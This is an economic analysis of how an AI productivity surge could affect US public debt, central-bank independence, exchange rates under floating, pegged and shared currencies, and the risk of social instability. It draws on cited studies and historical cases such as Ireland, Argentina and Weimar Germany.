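In February, the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) projected that federal debt would rise from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 120 per cent in 2036. It expected the primary deficit to shrink slightly, from 2.6 to 2.1 per cent of GDP, while interest costs grew from 3.2 to 4.6 per cent. The forecast assumed that AI would add only 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth in most of the private sector. It also assumed that the Fed would cut rates in 2026, but the Fed raised them, so interest costs will probably be higher than projected.

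Phillip Swagel, CBO's director, said in October that growth alone would probably not stabilise the debt. He roughly estimated that real growth would have to reach 5 or 6 per cent (Ma, 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that 3 per cent would be enough. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, puts the figure at 3.5 to 4 per cent, and the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Don't Count on Growth to Fix the Debt* (2026) puts it at 3.3 per cent.

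Much of the disagreement is probably about the interest rate. Swagel assumed rates of 4 to 5 per cent, which is closer to what the government pays on new debt. But the government pays interest of 3.2 per cent of GDP on debt of about 100 per cent of GDP, so its average rate is still only a little over 3 per cent. At that rate, with a primary deficit of 2.6 per cent of GDP, nominal growth of about 6 per cent, or real growth of about 4 per cent, would hold the debt ratio steady. Faster growth also tends to shrink the primary deficit, which would further lower the growth needed. Growth of 3.3 to 4 per cent might therefore be enough at first, but the government would need more as its old cheap debt matured.

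Even 3.3 per cent is optimistic. The Committee calculates that TFP would have to grow about 2.5 per cent a year for a decade. It has averaged 1 per cent over the past 20 years, and its highest ten-year average since the Second World War is 1.9 per cent.

Yale's Budget Lab has modelled a surge in which productivity grows 2.5 per cent a year for five years, up from 1.8 per cent over the past decade. If everyone who wants a job can find one, debt levels off at about 100 per cent of GDP in 2035, as Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports. If many people leave the workforce, the level of debt depends on how generously the government supports them.

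Dynan and colleagues look 30 years ahead. They add AI's effects to CBO's long-term projection, in which debt reaches 175 per cent of GDP.

| Scenario | Debt without the extra AI growth | Debt with it |
|---|---|---|
| Yale: full employment | 118% in 2035 | 100% |
| Yale: job losses, with aid of $5,500 a year per displaced worker | 118% in 2035 | 108% |
| Yale: job losses, with aid of $42,000 a year | 118% in 2035 | 112% |
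| Dynan and colleagues: TFP growth 0.5 points faster, everyone gains | 175% in 2056 | 136% |
| Dynan and colleagues: 0.5 points faster, only the top fifth gains | 175% in 2056 | 126% |
| Dynan and colleagues: 1 point faster, only owners of capital gain | 175% in 2056 | 126% |
| Dynan and colleagues: 1 point faster, workers and owners in the top fifth gain | 175% in 2056 | 81% |

The last two rows have the same growth, but their debt differs by 45 points of GDP because of how the tax system treats capital. Debt is lower when only the top fifth gains, because richer households pay higher tax rates.

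In the scenario where everyone gains, 30 of the 39 points of improvement come from government spending that grows more slowly than GDP, such as pensions that rise only with prices. Congress has usually let most other spending grow with the economy, so part of this improvement may never happen. Higher GDP and higher interest rates together account for only 7 points. This small net effect is consistent with the debt equation when growth and interest rates rise by similar amounts. If interest rates did not rise, debt would be another 12 points lower.

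Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), economists at Brookings and the Minneapolis Fed, modelled a bigger shock in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* They find that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the yearly deficit from about 6 to 2 per cent of GDP by 2036, but that other effects of AI could offset more than half of the gain. People might live longer and draw more benefits, displaced workers might need support, and income might shift to lightly taxed capital. Interest rates and military spending might also rise. Bove (2026), in *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt*, reports that the most disruptive scenario adds 3 million people of retirement age by 2036.

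Other forecasts are much less dramatic. Another Yale study, summarised in TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026), finds that rapid AI growth would add at most $216 billion to federal revenue in 2030, about a ninth of the 2026 deficit. The gain would be roughly twice as large if the labour share did not fall. The Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that AI will raise GDP by only 1.5 per cent by 2035 and nearly 3 per cent by 2055, according to Knowledge at Wharton. By the Committee's rule of thumb, the 2035 gain would lower debt by 2 to 3 per cent of GDP.

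The problem extends beyond the United States. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) projected in October 2025 that public debt worldwide would pass 100 per cent of world output by 2029. Countries that import their AI could face the higher interest rates without the extra tax revenue.

These studies cover growth of up to about 3 per cent a year. They suggest that AI could slow the rise in US debt or even stop it for a while, but that a government which spends the gains in advance would be worse off if they did not arrive.

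### Fiscal dominance

Under fiscal dominance, a central bank sets its policy rate based on the cost of government debt rather than on inflation. This can happen without any change in the law. *CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (Committee for Responsible Federal Budget, 2026) puts federal debt at about $31 trillion. If the interest rate on all of this debt rose by one percentage point, the government would eventually pay about $310 billion more a year. Unless Congress raised taxes or cut spending to cover this, the government would have to borrow more. Lenders might then demand higher rates, which would add to the deficit again.

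So far, debt has had a small effect on interest rates. Swagel estimated that each extra percentage point on the debt ratio raises long-term rates by 0.015 points. The 19-point rise that CBO projects by 2036 would then add about 0.3 points. The effect could grow if lenders begin to doubt that the government will ever balance its budget. A central bank might then keep rates low to prevent a default, and inflation would reduce the real value of the debt.

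In the United States, the Fed held down government bond yields from 1942 to help pay for the Second World War, and continued after the war ended. Inflation reached almost 20 per cent in early 1947 and more than 9 per cent in 1951, the year an agreement with the Treasury freed the Fed to set its own rates. Government debt fell from 106 per cent of GDP in 1946 to about half of GDP ten years later, helped by inflation, economic growth and budget surpluses. Bondholders paid for part of the reduction, since their interest was often well below inflation.

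An AI surge could bring on the same conflict if the natural rate rises before tax revenue does. It would also give politicians who want cheap borrowing a respectable argument, that productivity will soon bring inflation down. The argument may be correct, as it was in 1996, so the central bank has to judge it on the evidence for falling inflation. The signs of fiscal dominance are easier to recognise:

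- Officials mention the government's interest bill when they explain rate decisions.
- Long-term yields and expected inflation rise after the central bank cuts its rate.
- The central bank buys government bonds when markets are working normally.
- The government makes banks or pension funds hold more of its debt.
- The government borrows mostly for short periods and then presses for lower short-term rates.

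Any of these can also happen without fiscal dominance. For example, long-term yields can rise after a rate cut because investors expect faster growth, though expected inflation should then stay near the target. In October 2026 US long-term yields were at their highest in 24 years, but Ma attributes this partly to a strong economy, expensive oil and heavy borrowing by AI companies. The Fed raised rates in September even though this made new government borrowing more expensive, which is good evidence that the United States has not reached fiscal dominance.

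### What a debt manager can choose

A finance ministry can protect itself against rising rates by selling long-term bonds. Suppose that, in the 6 per cent row of the earlier table, the government refinances only a tenth of its debt each year instead of a fifth. After five years it owes 102 per cent of GDP instead of 108 if growth arrives, and 121 per cent instead of 128 if it does not. But investors usually want a higher yield on long bonds, and an extra half point on all its debt would cost the government about 2.5 per cent of GDP over the five years. It would also overpay for decades if AI disappointed and rates fell.

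The central bank can undo this protection by accident. When it buys a 30-year bond, it pays with reserves, which are commercial banks' deposits at the central bank and earn roughly the policy rate. The public sector as a whole has then replaced 30-year debt with debt whose interest rate can change overnight. The central bank and the finance ministry should therefore at least tell each other their plans.

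Inflation-linked bonds remove the government's temptation to inflate its debts away, and they can cost less to repay if prices fall. If prices fall 2 per cent a year for ten years, a British index-linked bond issued at £100 repays about £82. An American one issued at $100 still repays $100, because US law guarantees at least the original amount. Koenig points out that ordinary bonds are better in a war or similar emergency, when some inflation can spare the country a sudden rise in taxes. A government that sold only linked bonds would lose that option.

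Bonds linked to GDP protect against errors in the growth forecast. If all government debt grew in line with nominal GDP and paid 1 per cent interest on top, a primary deficit of 3 per cent of GDP would raise debt from 100 to about 120 per cent of GDP after five years. This holds in every row of the table, whether or not the growth arrived. The government would give up its windfall in a surge, but it would avoid owing 128 per cent if investors expected 6 per cent growth and got 2.

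Few governments have issued securities linked to GDP. Argentina did when it restructured its debts in 2005, and investors later sued over how it had calculated growth. A London court ruled against Argentina in 2023. Payments linked to GDP could also grow faster than tax revenue if most of the new income from AI went to lightly taxed capital. A small first issue would still be worthwhile, because its price would show how much growth investors expect and how much they charge to bear the risk. A government that does not know which growth case it is in would be safer doing most of its borrowing with long-term bonds than with short-term ones, even at the yields of late 2026.

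## Keeping currencies stable when countries gain unequally

If AI raises productivity and interest rates much more in some countries than in others, either exchange rates or price levels will have to adjust. A fall in a country's exchange rate can make its foreign-currency debt more expensive to repay, even without new borrowing. A central bank's options depend largely on whether its currency floats, follows the dollar or belongs to a monetary union.

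### The Balassa–Samuelson effect

The real exchange rate compares two countries' price levels in the same currency. It rises if a country's currency gains value or if its prices rise faster than prices abroad. In 1964 the economists Béla Balassa and Paul Samuelson explained why it tends to rise in countries whose export industries are becoming more productive:

1. Suppose that productivity in traded goods, such as cars and chips, grows 5 points a year faster at home than abroad. World markets set the prices of these goods, so wages in the industry can also grow 5 points faster.
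2. Nurses, builders and hairdressers could take factory jobs instead, so their employers have to match those wages.
3. Productivity in untraded services grows no faster than abroad, so their prices rise 5 points faster.
4. If 60 per cent of spending goes on these services, the country's price level rises 3 per cent a year relative to prices abroad (0.60 × 5 = 3).

With a floating currency, the central bank can keep inflation at 2 per cent while the currency rises by about 3 per cent a year. Prices of services then rise by 4 per cent a year, and prices of traded goods fall by 1 per cent. With a fixed exchange rate and 2 per cent inflation abroad, prices of traded goods rise by 2 per cent a year, prices of services by 7 per cent and the overall price level by 5 per cent. Exporters stay competitive in both cases because higher productivity offsets the higher wages.

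The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. Kikuchi's *Balassa–Samuelson in the Long Run* finds a stable positive link across countries after accounting for shocks common to all of them. But a standard trade model that uses only observed productivity produces effects that are too small and does not match the paths of individual countries.

### How AI could reverse the effect

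AI may raise productivity most in services, including some that countries rarely trade, such as schooling and health care. The calculation then has a second term:

change in real exchange rate ≈ 0.60 × (extra growth in traded goods − extra growth in services)

The next table assumes that growth and inflation abroad are both 2 per cent and that untraded services make up 60 per cent of both output and spending. All the extra growth comes from one sector.

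| Real growth at home | Real exchange rate, gains in traded goods | Real exchange rate, gains in services | Inflation with a fixed exchange rate (traded goods / services) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | no change | no change | 2% / 2% |
| 3% | +1.5% a year | −1% | 3.5% / 1% |
| 6% | +6% | −4% | 8% / −2% |
| 30% | +44% | −22% | 47% / −20% |

The 44 per cent figure is too high, because a country that increased its exports enough to grow 30 per cent a year would drive down the world price of those exports. If productivity grew equally fast in both sectors, the real exchange rate would not change.

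Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, find this reversed effect in an IMF model of the world economy. In their more optimistic scenario, AI raises output over ten years by more than 5 per cent in the US and by 2.7 per cent in low-income countries. Productivity rises so much in American schools and hospitals that US services become cheaper, and the dollar falls modestly in real terms. The result depends on how quickly schools and hospitals adopt AI, because the model's largest productivity gains are in AI-intensive industries whose products are traded internationally, and those gains tend to raise the dollar.

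### Ireland before and after the euro

Ireland shows what can happen when a fast-growing economy cannot set its own interest rate. Its gross national product (GNP), which leaves out the profits of foreign-owned companies, quadrupled between 1990 and 2007. *Whatever Happened to Ireland?* (Kelly, 2010) divides this growth into an export boom in the 1990s and a credit-financed construction boom after 2000. During the export boom, foreign companies built modern factories. Wages rose little at first because many people were unemployed and many emigrants were ready to return.

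Ireland adopted the euro in 1999, and its interest rates fell sharply in the run-up. *Ireland in EMU* (Honohan and Leddin, 2006) reports that from 1999 to 2004 GNP grew 5.7 per cent a year, inflation averaged 3.7 per cent and unemployment 4.4 per cent. The average real interest rate was −0.9 per cent. Because the ECB set its rate for the whole euro area, higher Irish inflation lowered the real rate and encouraged more borrowing. The Balassa–Samuelson effect was one source of that inflation. Another was the euro's fall against the dollar and sterling, which pushed up import prices sharply because Ireland did most of its trade outside the euro area.

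Honohan and Leddin calculate that Irish interest rates were about 4 percentage points below the Taylor rule from 1998 to 2004. But having a national currency had not guaranteed better policy, since rates were about 4 points above the rule from 1983 to 1997, when the authorities often had to defend an exchange-rate peg. They also think that following the rule would have been an overreaction at the end of 2000, when it implied rates above 14 per cent.

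The low rates mattered most in the property market. By Kelly's figures, bank loans equalled 60 per cent of GNP in 1997 but were twice as large as GNP by 2008, and construction grew to a fifth of the economy. Much of the money came from abroad. Irish banks' net foreign borrowing rose from 19 per cent of GNP in late 2003 to 64 per cent little more than three years later, according to Honohan's *Distinctive features of the Irish banking crisis*.

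When the boom ended, house prices fell by about half and unemployment rose to about 15 per cent. The government deficit reached 32 per cent of GDP in 2010, mostly because of bank rescues, and Ireland needed emergency loans from Europe and the IMF. Public debt rose from 25 per cent of GDP in 2007 to about 120 per cent in 2012.

The Irish authorities still had tools they did not use. Regling (2015) told the Irish parliament in *Introductory Statement by Klaus Regling to the Joint Committee of Inquiry* that tighter budgets and stricter mortgage limits could have moderated the boom. The budget looked balanced in 2007, but the IMF later calculated that the underlying deficit was 8.75 per cent, because so much revenue depended on property.

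The euro made Ireland's boom harder to control, but a national currency would probably not have prevented the crisis. Economics Observatory's *How did Ireland recover so strongly from the global financial crisis?* points out that Iceland and Latvia, which were outside the euro, also borrowed huge sums abroad. Euro membership also made the crash easier to finance, because the ECB lent to Irish banks. Without those loans, Ireland would have suffered a deep devaluation and high inflation, as Iceland did.

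### Who is gaining from AI in 2026

The clearest gains outside the United States are in countries that make AI hardware. Aldasoro and colleagues report large improvements in the terms of trade (export prices divided by import prices) of Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore, where chip prices have risen faster than import prices. National income in these countries has therefore grown much more than real GDP. For example, if chip exports equal 10 per cent of GDP and their price rises 30 per cent, the country can buy extra imports worth 3 per cent of GDP without producing more. A central bank that watched only real GDP would underestimate how much people could spend.

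The windfall goes to very few companies. In Korea, five firms earned 43 per cent of export revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27 per cent two years earlier. Countries that import data-centre equipment now pay more for it, and their terms of trade have worsened.

In Lane's scenario, Europe's savings go to AI projects in the United States and China, so Europe could gain income but little investment. He already sees signs of this, because euro-area investors hold many US technology shares and Europe imports a lot of American intellectual property. Chinese products also increasingly compete with European ones. The outflow of savings would tend to weaken the euro, so the ECB could face rising import prices when the euro-area economy needed lower interest rates.

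### What models of trade and capital flows add

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has estimated how AI's gains will spread through trade. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, start from experiments in which AI raised productivity on suitable tasks by about 30 per cent. They multiply this gain by the share of such tasks in each industry and by the expected growth in AI use in each country, then put the results into a model of world trade.

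In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per head over the next decade. The United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg are near the top because they have large finance and technology industries, and Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom. Differences in AI use matter more than differences in industry mix. If every country used AI as much as the United States, even those with the smallest gains would add about 0.7 points a year to labour productivity growth.

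A country gains little from AI if only other countries adopt it. When the OECD economists assumed that one country did not adopt AI while all the others did, the median country gained only about 0.03 points a year. It could buy cheaper imports, but its exporters lost sales to more productive foreign rivals. Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues explain in *AI and the global productivity divide* that this is bad for poorer countries, which have fewer of the knowledge-intensive services where AI helps most.

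The trade model leaves out the making of AI itself, so it misses the windfalls in Korea and Taiwan. It also leaves out cross-border investment, which *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (Toledo and Montes-Rojas, 2026) includes. In their model, an advance in AI raises the return on data centres and draws in foreign capital, but high geopolitical tension cuts the inflow by about 40 per cent. A rise in tension also weakens the currency, which makes imported AI equipment more expensive, so inflation rises while output falls.

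Economies that lag in AI lose 4 to 9 times as much from this tension as the leaders do. The exact ratio deserves little weight, because part of the difference comes from assuming that firms in lagging economies can borrow only 50 per cent of the value of their capital, compared with 75 per cent in leading ones.

Economists have long argued that a country can have only two of three things: a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and its own interest rate. Toledo and Montes-Rojas propose a "Fragmented-AI Trilemma", in which a country cannot combine its own monetary policy, an efficient supply of AI capital and protection from geopolitical shocks. For instance, a central bank that cuts its rate to help firms invest also weakens the currency, which raises the price of the chips those firms need.

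### Whether the dollar would rise or fall

The best argument for a stronger dollar is that AI could raise US real interest rates, because people expect higher incomes and firms want to borrow. If US rates are 1 percentage point higher than rates elsewhere for five years, investors will hold other currencies only if they expect the dollar to lose about 1 per cent a year. The dollar therefore has to jump by about 5 per cent first, so that it has room to fall.

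The table assumes that other countries grow 2 per cent a year with a natural rate of 1 per cent. It also assumes that the US natural rate rises one for one with US growth, and that the dollar returns to its old real value after five years.

| US real growth | Gap in real interest rates | Initial jump in the dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | none |
| 3% | 1 point | 5% |
| 6% | 4 points | 21% |
| 30% | 28 points | 240% |

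The last jump would be smaller in practice, because money leaving other countries would raise their interest rates too. Exchange rates often depart from this rule for years, so the rule is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its timing.

The main reason to expect a weaker dollar is that American services would become cheaper. The dollar would also fall if AI profits disappointed and foreign investors sold their US shares. But Cerutti and colleagues' estimate is for the dollar after ten years, and interest rates could raise it well before then. The dollar will therefore most likely rise while investment is booming and then fall. If investors have already bought dollars because they expected the boom, much of the rise may be over.

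The Fed's choice of target also affects the dollar. If real US output grows 6 per cent a year and the Fed keeps total spending growing at 4 per cent, US prices fall about 2 per cent a year. If foreign prices rise 2 per cent a year, the dollar can rise 2 per cent a year in currency markets and still fall 2 per cent in real terms.

### A floating currency

A country with a floating currency can keep its own policy rate unchanged when US rates rise, with most of the adjustment coming through a weaker currency. If the dollar rises 21 per cent and a fifth of consumer spending goes on imports priced in dollars, consumer prices see a one-off rise of about 4 per cent. The weaker currency also makes exporters more competitive, which helps to support jobs.

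The central bank can accept this rise in prices unless wages follow, in which case it has to raise its interest rate. It will have more freedom to choose if firms and the government have borrowed mostly in their own currency. Even then, investors may withdraw their money. Toledo and Montes-Rojas cite research in which the US monetary cycle accounts for 23 per cent of the variation in international capital flows.

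Countries that export chips may have the opposite problem. Their windfall can push up the currency and make their other exports uncompetitive, and Aldasoro and colleagues warn that it could also feed a bubble in property or shares. Governments can save part of the windfall abroad, as Norway does with its oil revenue, and regulators can limit property lending.

The warning signs are that wages and expected inflation rise each time the currency falls, and that foreign investors stop buying long-term bonds in that currency. In a chip-exporting country, a better warning sign is that property loans grow much faster than incomes outside the chip industry.

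### A peg to the dollar

Hong Kong, Saudi Arabia and several other economies fix their currencies to the dollar. If money can move freely, their central banks have to follow the Fed's interest rate. If the US grew 6 per cent a year with 2 per cent inflation, its neutral policy rate would be 7 per cent. An economy still growing 2 per cent a year needs a rate of about 3 per cent, so the higher rate required by the peg would cause a slump. Its currency would also rise with the dollar against the currencies of its other trading partners.

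The problem remains if the Fed lets US prices fall and keeps its rate at 3 per cent. The country with the peg then imports the falling prices, as countries did under the gold standard. With prices falling 2 per cent a year, a 3 per cent policy rate is a real rate of 5 per cent.

The authorities can restrict capital flows, support the economy through the budget, or spend their dollar reserves to defend the peg. Hong Kong kept its peg through the Asian crisis of 1997–98, but consumer prices then fell for more than five years. Argentina abandoned its peg in 2002, after a long recession and a run on its banks, and many borrowers with dollar debts were ruined. A government that doubts its peg will last should therefore change it while reserves are still large and dollar debts are small.

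A crisis is close when reserves fall month after month, local interest rates rise far above US rates and residents convert their savings into dollars. The danger is greatest if dollar debts due within a year exceed the reserves.

### A shared currency

The euro floats, so the euro area can adjust to higher US rates as a single country would, but its members cannot adjust separately. Filippucci and colleagues expect large gains from AI in Ireland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, but slower adoption in Greece and Latvia.

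If the ECB sets its policy rate at 3 per cent, a member with 5 per cent inflation has a real rate of −2 per cent, while one with stable prices has a real rate of 3 per cent. Credit is then cheapest in the fastest-growing members, as it was in Ireland.

Fast-growing members can run budget surpluses, and their regulators can limit mortgage lending, as Ireland has done since 2015. Slow-growing members need investment and help with adopting AI, which the ECB cannot provide. The ECB can lend to sound banks in a panic so that a shortage of cash doesn't close them.

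Inflation above the euro-area average does not by itself signal danger, because the Balassa–Samuelson effect would cause it even in a healthy economy. More worrying signs are banks borrowing heavily abroad, construction taking a growing share of workers and the budget depending on property taxes. Later signs are government bond yields rising well above Germany's and depositors moving their money to banks in other member countries.

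### Dollar debts in a poorer country

Higher US rates are most dangerous for poorer countries that have borrowed in dollars. In the Mercatus Center interview, Basil Halperin compared the risk to the early 1980s, when Paul Volcker's high interest rates contributed to debt crises in Latin America. Many of the region's loans had variable rates, so interest bills rose at once. Mexico announced in August 1982 that it could not make its debt payments, and other countries soon followed.

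Halperin also suggested that poorer countries may gain less from advanced robots, because cheap labour gives firms less reason to buy them. Such a country could face interest rates as high as America's without growing as fast.

Suppose a government has dollar debts equal to 50 per cent of GDP and pays 6 per cent interest on them. If the dollar rises 21 per cent, the debts grow to about 61 per cent of GDP. If the government then has to refinance at 10 per cent, its yearly interest bill eventually doubles from 3 to 6 per cent of GDP.

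Letting the currency fall helps exporters but makes foreign-currency debts harder to repay, while raising the policy rate to support the currency hurts borrowers at home. The central bank can therefore do little once the crisis has begun. Reserves can give the country more time, and an IMF loan can prevent an immediate default. If the debt is too large to repay, an early agreement with creditors to reduce it usually does less damage than years of spending cuts.

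Before US rates rise, governments can borrow more in their own currency and for longer periods, even at a higher interest rate. Regulators can stop banks from lending dollars to firms that earn only local currency. A chip exporter can repay a dollar loan after a devaluation, but a local property developer probably cannot.

The signs of trouble are much the same as under a peg, but dollar debts can also be hidden. State-owned companies may have borrowed with government guarantees, and local firms may have borrowed through foreign subsidiaries. A central bank that counts only the government's own bonds could think the country is safe until those companies all need dollars at once.

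## Judging which failures would destabilise a society

A financial loss can be enormous without threatening social order. Between 2000 and 2002 the Nasdaq share index fell by more than three-quarters and American shareholders lost trillions of dollars, but politics carried on much as before. In Argentina, the government froze bank accounts at the start of December 2001. By the end of the month, more than 30 people had died in riots, the president had resigned and the country had defaulted on its debts.

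### Four tests

Four questions help to tell an economic loss from a threat to social order:

1. How many households lose a large part of their income or savings?
2. How quickly do they lose it, compared with the time they need to adjust?
3. Can later policy reverse the loss?
4. Do people still trust the institutions that have to respond?

Argentina did badly on all of them. The freeze hit nearly everyone with a bank account overnight. The government then converted dollar deposits into pesos at 1.4 to the dollar, although a dollar soon cost more than 3 pesos, so savers permanently lost much of their money. Protesters wanted every politician out of office. The American shareholders lost their money over two and a half years, and their bank deposits stayed safe.

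The number of households that share a loss matters as well as its total size. If all US households shared a loss of $300 billion equally, each would lose about $2,300, which most could bear. If the same loss fell on only 3 million households, each would lose $100,000.

People can also fall far behind without becoming poorer. Suppose a pensioner starts with an average income, which then rises only with prices. After five years, it would be 91 per cent of the average if the economy grew 2 per cent a year, 86 per cent at 3 per cent growth, 75 per cent at 6 per cent and 27 per cent at 30 per cent. The pensioner could still buy the same food, but richer neighbours may bid up the rent. Very fast growth could therefore create a large, resentful group even if every household's income kept up with inflation.

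### Indebted farmers and the election of 1896

The deflation of 1873–96 hurt a large group slowly. About two in five American workers were in farming in 1890, and many farmers had mortgages. Their movement, the People's Party (the Populists), won 8.5 per cent of the presidential vote in 1892.

In 1896 the Democrats adopted the Populists' main monetary demand, the free coinage of silver. This would have let anyone take silver to the mint and receive dollars for it, with 16 ounces of silver counting as much as one ounce of gold. On the open market, an ounce of gold cost about 30 ounces of silver, so people would have brought in huge amounts of silver and the money supply would have grown. The Democratic candidate, William Jennings Bryan, lost to William McKinley by 47 per cent of the vote to 51 per cent.

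In a 2017 paper, Barry Eichengreen and three colleagues compared county results with local economic data. Bryan did better where mortgage rates were high, railways were scarce and crop prices had fallen over the previous decade. A further fall in crop prices could have won him the election, but only if it was large. These are correlations, and remote counties with expensive mortgages differed from others in many ways. Because deflation affected the whole country, the comparison also can't show how people would have voted if prices had been stable.

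The farmers' losses were partly reversible. New gold from South Africa and elsewhere raised prices after 1896, and the silver movement faded. Farmers could also pursue their demands through a major party, so the conflict stayed within the normal political system.

### Germany in 1930–33

Germany's losses came much faster. Unemployment rose from 1.4 million in 1928 to 5.6 million in 1932, and the Nazi Party's share of the vote rose from less than 3 per cent to more than 37 per cent. From 1930 Chancellor Heinrich Brüning cut spending and raised taxes by emergency decree, while the central bank let prices fall.

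*Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) covers about 1,000 districts and 100 cities in four elections between 1930 and 1933. The Nazis did better where austerity was harsher. Austerity one standard deviation harsher, a typical difference between places, was associated with a Nazi vote share 2 to 5 percentage points higher, according to Naked Capitalism's *Fiscal Austerity and the Rise of the Nazis* (2020).

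The evidence that austerity caused part of this difference is fairly good. The national government decided the cuts, and they fell hardest on cities that had depended most on national funding before the crisis, whatever their politics. The link also held between neighbouring districts on opposite sides of a state border, which had similar economies but different budgets. But 2 to 5 points is a small part of a rise of about 35. Comparing places also misses the effect of anything that hit all of Germany equally, including much of the deflation.

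Sebastian Doerr, Stefan Gissler, José-Luis Peydró and Hans-Joachim Voth studied the German banking crisis of July 1931. They found that the Nazi vote rose more in cities with closer ties to Danatbank, the large bank whose collapse set off the crisis. Those ties dated from before the crisis, which makes it more likely that the failure itself changed votes. The increase was greatest in cities with a history of antisemitism, and Nazi propaganda blamed the bank's Jewish chairman. The political effect of a financial loss may therefore depend on whom people blame for it.

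Unemployed workers, who had lost most, more often voted for the Communists or Social Democrats. People slightly better off, who feared higher taxes and the loss of benefits, tended to favour the Nazis. A government that counts only the unemployed could therefore underestimate the danger in an AI surge, because many office workers might fear for their jobs long before they lost them.

Mass unemployment alone does not explain the collapse of German democracy, because the United States suffered it too. American voters replaced their president in 1932 and got a different economic policy, whereas Brüning extended his programme after German voters turned against it in September 1930.

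### Financial crises, inflation and unemployment

Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch examined more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30 per cent on average, for example from 10 to 13 per cent. Governments' majorities shrank and street protests became more common. Most of these effects faded within ten years.

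They found no similar pattern after ordinary recessions or other severe economic shocks, so lost income alone probably doesn't explain it. Voters may blame a financial crisis on bankers and politicians, and they often resent paying for rescues. But the credit boom before a crisis, or a weak government that allowed it, could also have pushed voters towards the extremes.

Inflation can have a similar effect. Schularick, Jonathan Federle and Cathrin Mohr studied 365 elections in 18 advanced economies since 1948. When inflation was 10 percentage points higher than expected, extremist and populist parties won about 15 per cent more votes than they otherwise would have. The effect was stronger when real wages fell. Wars and oil shocks can raise inflation and also anger voters in other ways, so the figure is only a rough estimate of inflation's effect.

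Surveys help to explain the anger. In the 1990s the economist Robert Shiller asked people what bothered them most about inflation. Among the American public, 77 per cent said that it made them poorer, compared with 12 per cent of economists, who know that wages usually rise with prices in the long run. Stefanie Stantcheva's surveys of Americans in 2024 found that many credited pay rises to their own work and blamed the government for higher prices. The surveys did not measure how many votes inflation changes.

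Unemployment does more harm than inflation to each person it affects. Rafael Di Tella, Robert MacCulloch and Andrew Oswald used surveys of about a quarter of a million Europeans and found that a one-point rise in unemployment lowered average life satisfaction as much as a 1.7-point rise in inflation. But if unemployment rises from 4 to 7 per cent, most voters keep their jobs, whereas almost everyone notices 7 per cent inflation. A central bank that considered only votes would therefore worry too little about job losses.

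### The pressure on the Federal Reserve

Central bank independence means that elected politicians cannot tell the bank where to set interest rates or dismiss its officials for setting them too high. It is meant to stop governments from lowering rates before an election and causing inflation after it.

President Trump has tested that protection in the United States. In August 2025 he tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. The Justice Department later opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chairman, and closed it in April 2026. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*, reports that in June the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let Cook stay while she fights her dismissal. On the same day it let presidents fire the heads of other independent agencies at will.

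The ruling left the Fed with a special but narrow protection. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that nothing stops the president from "trying again" if Cook gets proper notice and a chance to respond. In October Trump set up a committee to investigate her and called a White House hearing for 5 November, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). Replacing her could give his appointees a majority of the seven governors. Four governors would have only a third of the 12 votes on interest rates, but a board majority also controls the appointment of the regional bank presidents, who hold five of those votes.

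Officials have also used AI to argue against higher rates. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, called AI a "huge positive supply shock" in October 2025 and cited Greenspan's example, as Axios' *Trump's economic adviser* reports. Shortly before the Fed raised its rate in September 2026, he said it didn't need to. Warsh made a similar argument before he became Fed chairman. Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, fears that if the AI boom stalls, Warsh might now overreact by giving up on further increases.

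AI optimists could justify low rates whatever happened, by pointing to falling costs if AI succeeded and weak demand if it disappointed. Money and Banking proposes that the Fed say in advance what evidence would change its mind, which would be a good safeguard against this.

So far the Fed has resisted the pressure. It raised its rate seven weeks before the midterm elections, and Trump blamed a "hostile board" rather than Warsh, according to AFP's *'In our lane'* (2026). The economist Pao-Lin Tien said in the article that inflation had been high for so long that an increase would have been hard to argue against. A better test of the Fed's resistance will come when inflation is close to target, productivity is growing quickly and the right decision is unclear.

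On 3 December Trump said that Warsh had phoned him to praise the economy, according to ABC News' *Trump says Federal Reserve chair Warsh reached out to praise economic growth* (2026). The Fed declined to comment. Presidents and Fed chairs have legitimate reasons to talk, but private calls make it harder for the public to believe that politics doesn't influence rate decisions.

### What political pressure does to inflation

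In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) searched presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials. Richard Nixon had 160 of these contacts, while Bill Clinton had 6. Because many such contacts are innocent, the study uses events in late 1971 to identify political pressure, when Nixon wanted Fed chairman Arthur Burns to lower rates before the 1972 election.

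The results suggest that six months of pressure half as strong as Nixon's raises prices by about 7 per cent over the following decade, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra inflation a year. Output does not rise and unemployment does not fall, so the president gets little in return. Pressure also raises expected inflation more than an ordinary rate cut does, probably because the public can see the pressure.

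The statistical method assumes that pressure lowers interest rates and raises prices. It can therefore estimate how large and lasting the inflation is, but it can't independently prove that pressure causes inflation. The estimate also depends heavily on one episode, although Drechsel gets similar results after adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s.

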